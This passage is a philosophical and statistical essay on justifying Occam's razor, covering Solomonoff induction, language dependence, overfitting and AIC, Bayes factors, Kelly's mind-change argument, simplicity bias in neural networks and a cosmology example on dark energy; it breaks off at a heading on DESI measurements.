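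Some dates have shorter descriptions than others. "Ten to the fourth" may be shorter than 14 arbitrary digits, and a million is easier to describe than 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter report that, after n sunrises, the method gives a probability of about 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor, to the sun failing to rise next. So it gives failure a slightly higher probability after a million sunrises than after 982,093. They defend this by arguing that simple numbers turn up more often in nature and technology, and they point out that the probability is tiny in both cases. The first point seems weak for the sun, since the day it fails to rise presumably has nothing to do with powers of ten.

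So far, the program only makes the sun stop being a star. Describing a cake takes far more code, although "cake" is a short word. In *Occam's Razor*, Yudkowsky explains why the length of an English sentence is a poor measure of complexity. "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it" is short only because the listener already knows what a witch is. The Norse thought an angry god was a simple explanation of lightning, but a program that simulates an angry god would be much longer than one that simulates Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism.

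A program for the cake theory would need to produce everything astronomers would see, including the crumbs. It might save some bits by simulating the Earth and copying a cake from a bakery. But picking out a patch of the Earth's surface 10 centimetres across takes about 56 bits, and the program would still have to specify when to copy the cake and how to enlarge it to the size of the sun.

Suppose, for illustration, that "always a star" takes 10 bits to describe, "a star, then darkness from day 10,000" takes 40, and "a star, then cake from day 10,000" takes 1,040. Then the darkness theory is 2^1,000 times as probable as the cake theory.

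"Then something else happens" covers every program that breaks the pattern on that day, whether the sun goes dark, turns green or becomes a cake. Its probability is the sum of the weights of all these programs. The sum is at least as large as the weight of the cake programs, since it includes them, and nearly all of it comes from changes with short descriptions. Someone using Solomonoff's method who learned that the sun would stop being a star tomorrow should therefore still think it very unlikely that the sun would become a cake.

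A theory also gains nothing by storing the data it is supposed to explain. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that lands HTTHHT. The theory that someone fixed the coin to land in exactly that order gives the tosses a probability of 1, which is 64 times their probability under a fair coin. But storing the six tosses adds six bits to the theory's description, which divides its prior by 64 and cancels the gain.

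### What the error bound guarantees

Solomonoff's method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose some program of length K produces the actual data, and let pₜ be the probability that the method gave to the bit that actually came at step t. Then, over an infinite future,

Σ (1 − pₜ) ≤ K ln 2 ≈ 0.69 K

The true program is never deleted, so it always contributes 2^−K to M(x), which means M(x) is at least 2^−K. M(x) is also at most the product of all the probabilities pₜ so far, so that product is at least 2^−K too. Taking logarithms shows that the sum of −ln pₜ is at most K ln 2. Since 1 − pₜ is never more than −ln pₜ, the sum of (1 − pₜ) is also at most K ln 2, which gives the bound.

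If the true program is 100 bits long, the total error is at most 69.3. The method can therefore give the true bit a probability below 1/2 at most 138 times in total. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a similar result for random sources whose probabilities a computer can calculate. For these sources, the method's probabilities converge to the true ones, except on a set of sequences with total probability zero.

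This is an impressive result for a method that starts with no information about its subject. But the bound limits only the total error, not how much of it falls tomorrow. It holds for *every* computable source, including one that produces a star until day 10,000 and then a cake. With that source, the method would give a high probability to a star tomorrow, be wrong, and then slowly adjust its predictions towards cake.

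Rathmanner and Hutter also describe a bound on the number of future errors, which depends mainly on how many bits are needed to describe the true source *given the data so far*. If a source repeats a picture that takes a million bits to describe, the first copy may cause many errors, but later copies should cause very few. They say the bound takes account of Hume's assumption that the future resembles the past, but doesn't rely on it. Few errors remain if the future does resemble the past, and there may be many if it doesn't. This is correct, but the farmer can't use it to find out which of these will happen, which is what the farmer wanted to know.

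### A language in which cake is simple

All these lengths depend on the programming language. The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each discovered independently. For any two universal languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

One can write an interpreter for B in language A. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in B turns it into a program in A, so c is the length of the interpreter and doesn't depend on x. Yudkowsky describes the effect of switching languages as "only a constant complexity penalty".

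But the constant can be large enough to reverse the cake theory's ranking. For example, we can make a new language from an ordinary one. In the new language, the single bit 0 is a complete program that produces a star until day 10,000 and then a cake. If a program begins with 1, the computer runs the rest as a program in the ordinary language.

| Theory | Length in the ordinary language | Length in the cake language |
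|---|---|---|
| Always a star | 10 bits | 11 bits |
| A star, then dark from day 10,000 | 40 bits | 41 bits |
| A star, then cake from day 10,000 | 1,040 bits | 1 bit |

The odds are 2^1,030 to 1 in favour of the star in the ordinary language, but 1,024 to 1 in favour of the cake in the cake language. The cake language is universal, and the error bound and the invariance theorem also apply to it. Past sunrises can't decide between the two programs, because neither has made a wrong prediction yet. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) calls languages like the cake language "gruesome", after Goodman's invented colour, grue.

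Rathmanner and Hutter consider such languages a philosophical nuisance that arises only when someone designs them deliberately. They would restrict the method to "natural" languages, and suggest that a language is natural if it has a short interpreter in some agreed reference language. The cake language fails this test because its interpreter has to contain a description of the whole cake. But they admit that nobody has agreed on a reference language, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

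Comparing how easily each language can imitate the other doesn't break the circle, because the result depends on how the cake language is defined. As it stands, the cake language can run any ordinary program with one extra bit, while the ordinary language needs over a thousand bits to imitate the cake language. But if the cake language required a 1 followed by two thousand 0s in front of every ordinary program, the ordinary language would be the one that takes more bits to imitate. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find a version of Solomonoff's probabilities that doesn't depend on the machine, and concluded that the dependence can't be completely removed.

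According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on the choice of machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine. He later accepted the choice as a subjective way of putting in what one already knows. That seems right. Almost everyone already finds the cake theory implausible, and that is why they can see that the cake language is rigged.

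### Titelbaum's general result

The problem extends beyond computer programs. In *Not Enough There There*, Titelbaum (2010) considers evidence that favours the sun, rather than a giant Cadillac, coming over the horizon tomorrow, without logically entailing or ruling out either. Titelbaum proves that in any such case, one can construct a language, at least as expressive as the original, in which swapping some of the predicates exchanges the two hypotheses but leaves the evidence unchanged. A rule based only on the form of the sentences must therefore treat the two hypotheses alike. To favour the sun, a rule has to treat some properties as special before any evidence comes in.

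Any procedure that favours one of two hypotheses given the evidence, including choosing the simplest theory or the best explanation, needs the same kind of bias. In Solomonoff's method, the bias comes from the choice of programming language.

People can't work out the list of special properties from their evidence, because they would need the list to know what the evidence favours. Titelbaum doesn't claim to show that they can't work it out by reflection alone, but he points out that the obvious tests fail. For example, a test that rejects any property whose definition changes with the date would reject "at home". That phrase applied to three different places during his years as a graduate student, but it was still a good prediction that he would be at home at the end of each day.

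### Waiting for the languages to agree

Defenders of Solomonoff can answer that the choice of language matters less as data come in. If the sun is still a star on day 10,000, the cake speaker has to discard their one-bit program, and from then on they will expect much the same as everyone else. Neth accepts that this generally happens. Any two of Solomonoff's predictors each give some weight to every possibility the other gives weight to, so by a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins their predictions almost surely converge. But Neth adds that eventual convergence gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue" after any finite number of emeralds. Someone could also have started with a language in which the one-bit program describes the sun turning into cake on day 10,001.

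Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction* that the order of the choices matters a lot. If people fix two languages and then watch a growing string, the string's complexity *per bit* in the two languages converges. But if they start with a particular string and then choose the languages, the difference in complexity can be "literally anything". The farmer is in the second situation, with a fixed record of past mornings and a free choice of language. Even if the languages are fixed first, the two predictors never come to agree on some sequences.

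Another difficulty is practical, since nobody can run Solomonoff's method. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no method anyone can run will learn every computable pattern. For any computable method of prediction, we can build a sequence that defeats it. At each step, we calculate the probability the method gives to the next bit being 1. If that is at least 1/2, we write 0, and otherwise we write 1. The method never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the sequence, even though the sequence follows a rule that a computer can carry out.

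Solomonoff's predictor escapes this argument only because it isn't computable. One can approximate it, for instance by giving up the search for short programs after a fixed time. But the approximation is computable, so there is some pattern that it can't learn, and a different approximation may fail on a different pattern. Neth shows that two approximations may never converge, and that the same evidence may even drive them towards complete disagreement. So if defenders answer the worry about computability by appealing to approximations, they can't also answer the worry about language by appealing to convergence.

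### Infinitely many theories

Another argument for simplicity doesn't depend on choosing a language. There are infinitely many possible programs, and their probabilities, like those of the dated cake theories, can't add up to more than 1. So whatever order the programs are listed in, their probabilities must approach zero along the list.

There are only finitely many programs of each length, so beyond some length every program has a probability below 1/1,000, and beyond some greater length, below a millionth. Nobody can keep giving higher probabilities to longer programs indefinitely. In this sense, everyone who spreads their belief over infinitely many theories must eventually favour shorter ones, even if they reject Occam's razor.

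But "eventually" can be a very long way off. A person can give a probability of 0.99 to a single theory that is a billion bits long, spread the remaining 0.01 over all the others, and still be consistent with the argument. They can even prefer longer programs to shorter ones up to a trillion bits, as long as that preference ends at some length.

The argument also works for every other list. If we order theories by their length in the cake language, the probabilities must also shrink along that list, and the cake theory is near the top. The same is true if we order them by any other criterion, even an arbitrary one, as long as only finitely many theories tie at each rank. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the cake theory is less probable than the star theory, which is what we wanted to know.

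### Computability does the work

Rathmanner and Hutter think Solomonoff's method provides a fundamental justification for Occam's razor. They start by treating all programs equally and derive a preference for short descriptions. The error bound then seems to support this preference, since a method that favours simple continuations is reliable.

Sterkenburg argued in 2016 that this gets the explanation wrong, because the guarantee of limited error comes from giving the true source some weight. If someone spreads their prior over a list of possible sources, gives the true one a weight of W and predicts by Bayes' theorem, their total expected error, on a suitable measure, is at most −log₂ W. For a weight of 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits, whether they chose that weight because the source was simple, because it was beautiful or at random.

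Solomonoff's predictors are a special case of this. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved that they are exactly the Bayesian predictors that give some weight to every "effective" source and choose the weights in an effective way. Roughly, "effective" means that a computer can calculate ever closer lower estimates of the probabilities. Choosing a programming language therefore amounts to choosing a prior. Sterkenburg concludes that the reliability result shows only that predictors which assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective.

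If the sun remains a star, the bound on total error is 6.9 for a user of the ordinary language in the table and 7.6 for a user of the cake language. If the sun turns into cake, the bounds are 721 and 0.7 respectively. So the bound gives us hardly any reason to avoid the cake language, even if the sun stays a star.

In his 2026 paper, Sterkenburg adds that it isn't clear the simplicity preference has any effect. One can define the same class of predictors by writing programs with a biased coin instead of a fair one, and then a program's weight no longer depends only on its length. Every predictor, even the prophet who is 99% sure of cake tomorrow, also obeys Occam's razor in the sense that it favours short descriptions in *some* code. This is because one can always design a code that gives short names to whatever the predictor considers probable.

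The 2016 paper ended more hopefully, suggesting that computability may be a limit on us and not on the world. If every method that people could use is effective, Solomonoff's predictor might do as well as any possible method, and that would be a good reason to treat it as an ideal. Sterkenburg now rejects this. The probabilities that the predictor gives to whole strings are effective, but making a prediction requires dividing one by another, and the result is not effective. A computer can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right prediction, but an estimate is not guaranteed to be better than the one before it. Anyone who wants a prediction by a deadline has to stop at some point. If they follow a computable rule for when to stop, they are using a computable method, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

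The remaining assumption is that the world itself is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption, because scientific models consist of precise rules that one could program, with a source of random bits added for quantum mechanics. Sterkenburg sees little reason to infer a limit on nature from a limit on what people can calculate. It doesn't matter for the farmer who is right, because a sun that turns into cake tomorrow is just as computable as one that doesn't.

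## Drawing a curve through measured points

Suppose an intelligence test asks what comes after 1, 2, 4, 8. Most people answer 16, because each number is double the one before. Gilboa and Samuelson (2009), in *Preferring Simplicity*, imagine a test-taker called Lloyd who answers 7, using the formula

f(n) = −(1/3)n⁴ + (7/2)n³ − (73/6)n² + 18n − 8

This gives 1, 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1 to 4, and 7 for n = 5. Lloyd could have defended any other answer just as well. The product (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) is 0 when n is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and 24 when n is 5. Adding a suitable multiple of it to a formula that fits the first four numbers can therefore make the fifth number any value without changing the first four.

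The simple answer is sometimes wrong. If the pieces aren't moved between cuts, 0, 1, 2 and 3 straight cuts can divide a cake into at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 pieces. The simplest guess is that the maximum doubles with each cut, which would give 16 pieces for 4 cuts, but the maximum is 15.

Gilboa and Samuelson conclude that people can't learn from evidence alone and also need some independent ranking of theories. Someone who tries theories in order of simplicity, dropping each one when it fails, will normally reach the true theory if it is on their list. Someone who judges theories only by fit, and so treats all the surviving ones alike, may never predict better than chance. But Gilboa and Samuelson allow that the ranking could come from plausibility or even social norms. Like the argument from infinitely many programs, their result supports having *some* ranking more than it supports ranking by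 simplicity.

Doubling and Lloyd's formula both fit perfectly. Real measurements contain errors, though, so a simple law usually fits them less well than a complicated one. Statisticians have two well-developed reasons for preferring the simple law anyway. One is that simpler models often predict better. The other is that a good fit is weaker evidence for a model that could have fitted almost anything.

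### Overfitting

Suppose someone hangs weights from a spring and measures how far it stretches. The spring stretches by 2 cm per kilogram, but each reading is off by 1 or 2 mm.

| Weight (kg) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch (cm) | 2.1 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 10.1 | 11.9 |

The best straight line misses every point by less than 2 millimetres. A polynomial of degree 5 has six adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all six points exactly.

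Now they add a seventh kilogram. The line predicts a stretch of 13.9 cm, close to the true 14. The polynomial predicts 4.2 cm, as if the extra kilogram would make the spring shrink by nearly 8 cm. Its prediction works out as

6 × 11.9 − 15 × 10.1 + 20 × 7.8 − 15 × 6.2 + 6 × 3.9 − 2.1 = 4.2

The reading for 4 kg was 2 millimetres too low. Multiplying that reading by 20 lowers the prediction by 4 cm.

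Statisticians call this overfitting. The model fits the data so closely that it reproduces their errors along with the pattern. A model can also underfit, for example by predicting the same stretch for every weight. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, describes the trade-off in the usual terms of bias and variance. Adding adjustable numbers lowers a model's bias, which is how far off its predictions are on average, but raises its variance, which is how much the predictions would change if someone took the readings again.

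### Akaike's criterion

In 1973 the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a model will predict new data using only the data it has already been fitted to. His criterion is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and L is the highest likelihood that the model can give the data when people adjust those numbers to fit. A lower score is better.

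If the measurement errors follow a bell curve of known width, −2 ln L is just a measure of misfit. One divides each miss by the typical size of an error, squares it and adds up the results. (There is also a constant, but it is the same for every model.) With a typical error of 0.15 cm, the spring gives these scores:

| Model | k | Misfit | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same stretch for every weight | 1 | 3,045 | 3,047 |
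| Straight line | 2 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| Parabola | 3 | 4.9 | 10.9 |
| Polynomial of degree 5 | 6 | 0 | 12 |

The straight line has the best score. The best-fitting parabola for these readings is the straight line itself, so the parabola's third parameter adds 2 to its score without improving the fit.

The 2 corrects for the difference between fitting old readings and predicting new ones. If the same six weights were hung again, each new reading's error would add about 1 to the misfit, so even the true law would have a misfit of about 6. The polynomial passes through the old readings, so the six old errors would add another 6. Its expected misfit is therefore 12, which is exactly its AIC. The old errors affect only two numbers in the line, so its expected misfit is 6 + 2 = 8, and its AIC of 8.9 is an estimate of that. In general, each adjustable number makes the misfit about 1 lower than the true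 law's on the old data and about 1 higher on new data, a gap of 2 per number.

Philosophers paid little attention to this way of estimating predictive accuracy until Forster and Sober's *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories…* (1994) applied it to the problem of choosing a curve. The traditional view was that data can't determine what form of curve to draw, so people have to rely on prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory. Forster and Sober argued that data can support a choice of form, because people can use them to estimate how accurately each form will predict. In their view, simplicity matters only because it affects accuracy. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, sees this as another case in which simplicity stands in for background facts.

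I think Forster and Sober's argument is the most convincing defence of simplicity so far, because it doesn't require the assumption that the world is simple.

It assumes that the new data come from the same process as the old, so it provides no argument against someone who expects the spring, or the sun, to behave differently tomorrow.

A false law can also predict better than the true one. Kelly notes that even if God gave someone the true form of a complicated law, fitting its many numbers to a few noisy readings could give worse predictions than an oversimplified law would. In *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*, Sober notes that scientists often test models they already know to be true or false. Engineers use a straight line to relate a spring's stretch to its load, although no real spring stretches in exact proportion.

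### The penalty for spreading predictions

The second justification concerns which model the evidence supports. Suppose some quantity is exactly 0 under a simple model, but equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10 under a flexible one. Someone measures the quantity with an instrument whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

On the simple model, a reading of x has a probability density of

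(1/√(2π)) e^(−x²/2)

which is 0.242 for a reading of 1 and 0.0044 for a reading of 3. On the flexible model, the density is the average over all the values the quantity might have. That comes to about 1/20 = 0.05 for any reading well inside the range.

So a reading of 1 favours the simple model by 0.242/0.05, or about 5 to 1. The flexible model can match the reading by setting the quantity to 1, but it also assigns probability to readings like −7 and 9, which didn't happen. A reading of 3 favours the flexible model by 0.05/0.0044, or about 11 to 1, because an error that large would be rare if the quantity were 0. The penalty for complexity comes entirely from the rule that each model's probabilities must add up to 1.

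In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) distinguish this kind of simplicity, which means allowing few outcomes, from having few parts. A theory can have one without the other. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it incurs little penalty for the range of outcomes it allows. Conversely, a suitably chosen formula with a single adjustable number can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant.

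The size of the penalty depends on the range that the flexible model allows:

| Reading | Range −10 to 10 | Range −100 to 100 | Range −1,000 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 1 for simple | 80 to 1 for simple | 800 to 1 for simple |
| 1 | 5 to 1 for simple | 48 to 1 for simple | 480 to 1 for simple |
| 3 | 11 to 1 for flexible | 1.1 to 1 for flexible | 9 to 1 for simple |

With a reading of 3, widening the range to ±100 makes the result nearly even, and widening it to ±1,000 reverses it. Someone could also cheat in the other direction by choosing a range of 2 to 4 after seeing the reading, which would give 77 to 1 against the simple model. People therefore need a reason for the range that doesn't come from the reading. Earlier experiments sometimes provide a good one. Without one, the Bayes factor can mostly reflect an arbitrary choice, which is a problem for cosmologists who use this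 penalty to compare theories of dark energy.

Akaike's criterion can give a different answer for the same example. The simple model has no adjustable numbers, so its score is x². The flexible model has one, which can be set equal to the reading, so its score is 2. The lower score is better, so the criterion favours the flexible model whenever the reading is more than 1.41 away from 0, however wide the model's range. With the range of ±10, the Bayes factor doesn't favour the flexible model until the reading is more than 2.04 away. For a reading of 1.8, Akaike's criterion favours the flexible model, while the Bayes factor is 1.6 to 1 in favour of the simple one.

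The two methods serve different purposes, so they don't contradict each other. If the quantity really is 0, Akaike's criterion will pick the flexible model about 16% of the time, and taking a million readings doesn't lower that rate. Kelly gives a similar example with two quantities, and concludes that the criterion isn't meant for finding the true theory. But the mistake has little effect on predictions, because after a million readings the flexible model's estimate will be so close to 0 that the two models predict almost the same thing.

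### Which possibilities should start out equal?

Kelly also objects to the Bayesian penalty. Suppose a simple theory can be true in one way and a complex theory in 20, and the evidence rules out all but one of the 20. If each theory starts with a probability of 1/2, each version of the complex theory starts with 1/40. After the evidence, the odds are 1/2 to 1/40, or 20 to 1 in favour of the simple theory.

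But the surviving version of the complex theory fits the evidence just as well as the simple theory. It is less probable only because it started with a lower probability. Kelly says one could equally well give each of the 21 possibilities a starting probability of 1/21, which would make the final odds even. The starting probabilities can't be equal both between the theories and among all their versions.

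The penalty is still real, because the Bayes factor favours the simple theory by 20 on both ways of dividing up the probability. On the second way, though, the simple theory starts out 20 times less probable than the complex one, which exactly cancels this advantage. So the evidence favours the simple theory over the complex theory *as a whole*, but whether to believe the simple theory still depends on the priors.

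The penalty also applies only when theories assign different probabilities to the possible readings. Suppose a theory says that the quantity is 0 and that between zero and a million undetectable particles surround the instrument. The number of particles is an extra adjustable number, but the theory gives every reading the same probability as the simple model does, so the Bayes factor is 1. Akaike's reasoning doesn't justify a penalty here either. He penalizes an adjustable number because errors in the data can distort its estimate, and no reading can change the estimate of the number of undetectable particles. Neither justification gives a reason to choose between empirically equivalent theories.

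The cake theory incurs the penalty only if it leaves the date open. A version with the date set as tomorrow from the start is so far at no disadvantage to the star theory.

### Jeffreys's simplicity postulate

People can also favour simple laws directly, by giving them higher prior probabilities. The mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed this in 1921. Jeffreys measured simplicity mainly by how many adjustable numbers a law has. He was considering infinitely many competing laws, and he couldn't give them all the same positive probability because the total would be infinite. Fleig-Goldstein's seminar notes on a book by Sober illustrate unequal priors with polynomials. The simplest kind gets a prior of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, which adds up to 1.

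Unlike the Bayesian penalty, this preference exists before any evidence comes in. Suppose someone gives the simple model described above a prior twice that of the flexible one. A reading of 3 then leaves the flexible model ahead by 5.6 to 1 instead of 11 to 1. Priors like these can also separate theories that make identical predictions, which the other two methods can't do.

Karl Popper objected that such priors break the rules of probability. A straight line has the form y = a₀ + a₁x, and a parabola has the form y = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x². Every line is therefore a parabola with a₂ = 0, and a special case can't be more probable than the general case that includes it.

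Jeffreys's defenders can avoid this by requiring a₂ to be nonzero in the parabola. The two hypotheses then exclude each other, and either may be the more probable. Sober finds it implausible that a₂ is more likely to be exactly 0 than not. Fleig-Goldstein replies that this begs the question, since Jeffreys's postulate asserts just what Sober finds implausible. Which of them is right probably depends on the case. If nothing would make a₂ exactly 0, that value would be a remarkable coincidence. But if a law may require a₂ to be 0, that value deserves some probability of its own, as in Huemer's repair of Laplace's rule.

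According to Fleig-Goldstein, Jeffreys offered no real argument for favouring simple laws. He seems to have thought that people can't learn from experience without the simplicity postulate, and that everyone assumes they can learn. But people can also learn from experience using Laplace's rule, which gives no special weight to simple laws. Learning requires a prior that connects the past with the future, and Jeffreys's is only one of many that do.

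### Changing one's mind as few times as possible

Kelly thinks all these defences either assume that the truth is simple or miss the point. A rule that always recommends the simplest theory can't indicate which theory is true, just as a thermometer with no mercury can't indicate the temperature. He instead looks for a way the rule could help people find the truth without indicating what it is.

He compares it to asking for directions in a small town. A local tells every lost driver to take the same road to the highway, without knowing where any of them is going. The advice is still good, because drivers who ignore it usually have to turn round and come back.

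In Kelly's main example, a machine emits particles at irregular times and will eventually stop, but nobody knows when. The task is to say how many particles it will emit in total. Two have appeared so far. Someone following Occam's razor says "two", and changes their answer to "three" only if a third appears. A bolder person says "three" now. If nothing happens for long enough, the bolder person must switch to "two", or they will never reach the truth if no more particles come. If a third particle then appears, they must return to "three", so they have changed their mind twice, while the follower of Occam's razor has done so only once.

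Kelly argues that choosing a curve has the same structure as the particle example. Each extra term in a polynomial is like another particle, because its effect may be too small to notice until measurements become precise enough. Someone who starts with a line adds a term when a line no longer fits the data, but someone who starts with a parabola may have to drop the extra term and then bring it back.

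The same reasoning favours predicting that the sun will stay a star over predicting that it will turn into cake. Someone who predicts cake on day 10,000 may see that day pass, switch to "never", and then see the sun turn into cake on day 20,000. Someone who said "never" from the start would have changed their mind only once. This argument doesn't depend on a programming language, because a prediction of cake on a particular date can be checked on that date, but no finite number of days can establish that the cake will never come.

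This argument compares worst cases. If a third particle appears a minute from now, the person who said "two" has to change their mind, while the person who said "three" never does. Anyone with reason to expect another particle soon might sensibly say "three". Kelly agrees that his argument doesn't make the simplest theory more likely to be true. Knowing that expecting a star will limit how often he changes his mind doesn't much help the farmer decide whether to sow wheat today.

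The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a friend of Kelly's, favours this approach in a notebook page also called *Occam's Razor*. He thinks that experience plainly contradicts the hope that the truth is simple, and that nearly every other defence of the razor is circular or addresses a different question. He finds some of the definitions in Kelly's proofs, such as those of "complexity" and "faster", less than compelling, but expects them to be fixable. Kelly's argument also needs evidence that would eventually correct a wrong choice, so it can't apply to permanently underdetermined theories.

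### Neural networks that fit the same data

An experiment can at least test whether a preference for simplicity helps on particular problems. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this with neural networks, which are programs that people train on examples by adjusting many numbers, called weights.

Each network had to learn a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every combination of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so 2¹²⁸ rules are possible. The researchers trained each network on 64 of the combinations until it got all of them right, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules agree with any set of 64 training examples. All of those rules give the training data a likelihood of 1, so any preference among them has to come from the prior.

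The prior here is the probability that a network with randomly chosen weights will compute a given rule. Networks favour simple rules, meaning those whose list of 128 answers a standard compression program can shorten a lot. The researchers could weaken this bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, so they compared networks that fitted the same data but favoured simple rules to different degrees.

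When the true rule was simple, the strongly biased networks made far fewer errors on the new combinations than the weakly biased ones, but both did poorly when the rule was very complex. A learner that picks at random among all the rules that fit did no better than chance.

The bias has to be very strong to help, because complex rules vastly outnumber simple ones. The number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the strongly biased networks, the probability of each rule falls roughly as 2^−K. This cancels the growth, so the networks are about equally likely to produce rules at every level of complexity. If the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), rules of complexity 100 would together be about a trillion times as probable as rules of complexity 20. The weakly biased networks still made the simplest rules about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule, but this bias was too weak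 to help.

The researchers also tried discarding every rule above a chosen level of complexity. If the limit was below the true rule's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data. They made the fewest errors when the limit equaled that complexity. Raising it further made the random learner steadily worse but hardly affected the strongly biased networks, which rarely chose complex rules anyway.

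An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reported a similar pattern for pictures of handwritten digits and small photographs. Networks with a weaker bias made more errors on new images, and their disadvantage shrank when the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter or half of the training images. These problems were too large for the full calculation, so the evidence for the same explanation is less direct. The researchers also couldn't make the bias much stronger than usual, and they say it remains an open question why neural networks work so well.

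### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems limit what such experiments can show about simplicity in general. As Mingard and colleagues explain, the strongly biased network, the weakly biased network and the random learner do equally badly on average over *every* possible true rule.

Once the 64 training answers are fixed, there are 2⁶⁴ ways to fill in the other 64. For each remaining combination, half of these ways assign a 0 and half assign a 1, so any prediction a learner makes is right in exactly half of them. Treating all rules as equally probable is the same as treating each answer as an independent toss of a fair coin, and under that prior, past answers provide no information about future ones.

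One could also build a network that favours the wrong rules. The starting point is a network strongly biased towards simple rules and a fixed random list of 128 zeros and ones. Wherever the list has a 1, the network's answer is flipped, and so is the correct answer used in training. The new network learns just as easily, but it favours rules that look simple only after the flipping, so it would do badly on the simple rules in the experiment.

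So the experiments give good evidence that a bias towards simplicity helps when the true rule is simple. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of neural networks on many scientific problems means that their biases match something deep about the structure of nature. That is a reasonable conclusion from the problems people have tried, but extending it to new problems requires another inference from the observed to the unobserved.

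### When simpler models do worse

Dubova and colleagues doubt that scientists should prefer simpler models in general. They agree that simplicity helps when the simplifying assumptions are right. If most untested drugs have no effect, then assuming that a new drug has none will usually improve predictions. But aspirin is known to affect the body in many ways, so a model on which it has several side effects may predict better than one on which it has none. They also report little evidence that complex models predict which offenders will commit another crime better than simple models based on a few important facts.

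Leaving variables out of a model can even reverse its result. In one example, the price of a LEGO set may appear to rise with the minimum age on the box, fall with it, or be unrelated to it, depending on which other variables the model includes, such as the number and weight of the pieces.

They also describe a finding that seems to contradict the lesson of the spring. Researchers fitted polynomials to noisy points from a curve of degree 3. As expected, a polynomial of degree 3 predicted well and one of degree 20 predicted badly, but one of degree 1,000 predicted well again. Statisticians call this double descent, because the prediction error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gets more adjustable numbers.

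Only one polynomial of degree 5 passes through the six spring readings, and it swings wildly. Infinitely many polynomials of degree 1,000 pass through them, and some of those are smooth. Common fitting procedures tend to find the smooth ones, even when nobody has built in a preference for simplicity. This is a serious problem for measuring simplicity by counting adjustable numbers, but less of a problem for simplicity in general, since the smooth curve is simpler in another sense. The networks in Mingard and colleagues' experiments likewise had many more weights than training examples, but the rules they learned were mostly simple.

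Dubova and colleagues recommend that scientists sometimes begin with a complex model and simplify it later, instead of starting simple and adding parts. In one study they describe, psychologists fitted a complex machine-learning model to about 40 million moral decisions people made in an online experiment, then used it to find what their simpler theories of moral judgement had left out.

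## Is dark energy constant?

In the standard model of cosmology, the density of dark energy never changes. A more flexible model allows it to change as space expands. Recent measurements fit the flexible model better, but cosmologists disagree about whether the improvement is large enough to justify giving up the simpler one.

### Why cosmologists infer dark energy

Expanding space stretches the light that crosses it. The amount of stretching, or redshift, shows how much the universe has grown since the light set out. To work out how fast it grew, astronomers also need distances, some of which they get from Type Ia supernovae. These exploding stars all reach nearly the same brightness, so the ones that look fainter must be farther away.

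Matter attracts matter, so the expansion of a universe containing only matter and light should slow down. In the late 1990s, supernova measurements showed that the expansion is speeding up. *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* (Ferreira, Wolf and Read, 2025) describes earlier hints that something was missing. For example, a universe made only of matter would be younger than the oldest observed star clusters.

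"Dark energy" is the name for whatever is making the universe's expansion speed up. In the standard model, it makes up about 70% of the energy in the universe, dark matter about 25%, and ordinary matter about 5%. Wolf and Read quote the cosmologist Jim Peebles, who called the model's ingredients the "simplest ideas that would allow a fit to the observations". The model has since gained further support by correctly predicting details of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe.

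### Two more adjustable numbers

Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, which is its pressure divided by its energy density. If w is constant and distances in the universe grow by a factor of a, the density changes by a factor of

a^(−3(1 + w))

Ordinary matter has a w of about 0, so doubling all distances divides its density by 8. If dark energy has w = −1, the exponent is 0 and its density stays the same. If w were −0.9, its density would fall by 19% each time distances doubled.

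The standard model sets w to −1 at all times. The rival that cosmologists usually test it against is

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here a is the size of the universe compared with today, so it is 1 now and was 0.5 when distances were half as large. w₀ is the value of w today, and wₐ determines how different w was in the past. Constant dark energy is the special case where w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0, just as a straight line is a special case of a parabola. The model with varying dark energy can therefore always fit the data at least as well.

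One of the fits below has w₀ = −0.752 and wₐ = −0.86. In that fit, w was about −1.18 when the universe was half its present size, and it rose past −1 when the universe reached 71% of that size. Dark energy gets denser as space expands while w is below −1, and less dense once w is above −1. Its density therefore peaked a little over four billion years ago, at about 13% above today's value. With everything else unchanged, this would have made the universe expand only about 3% faster at that time, so testing the rival takes very precise measurements.

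### What DESI measured

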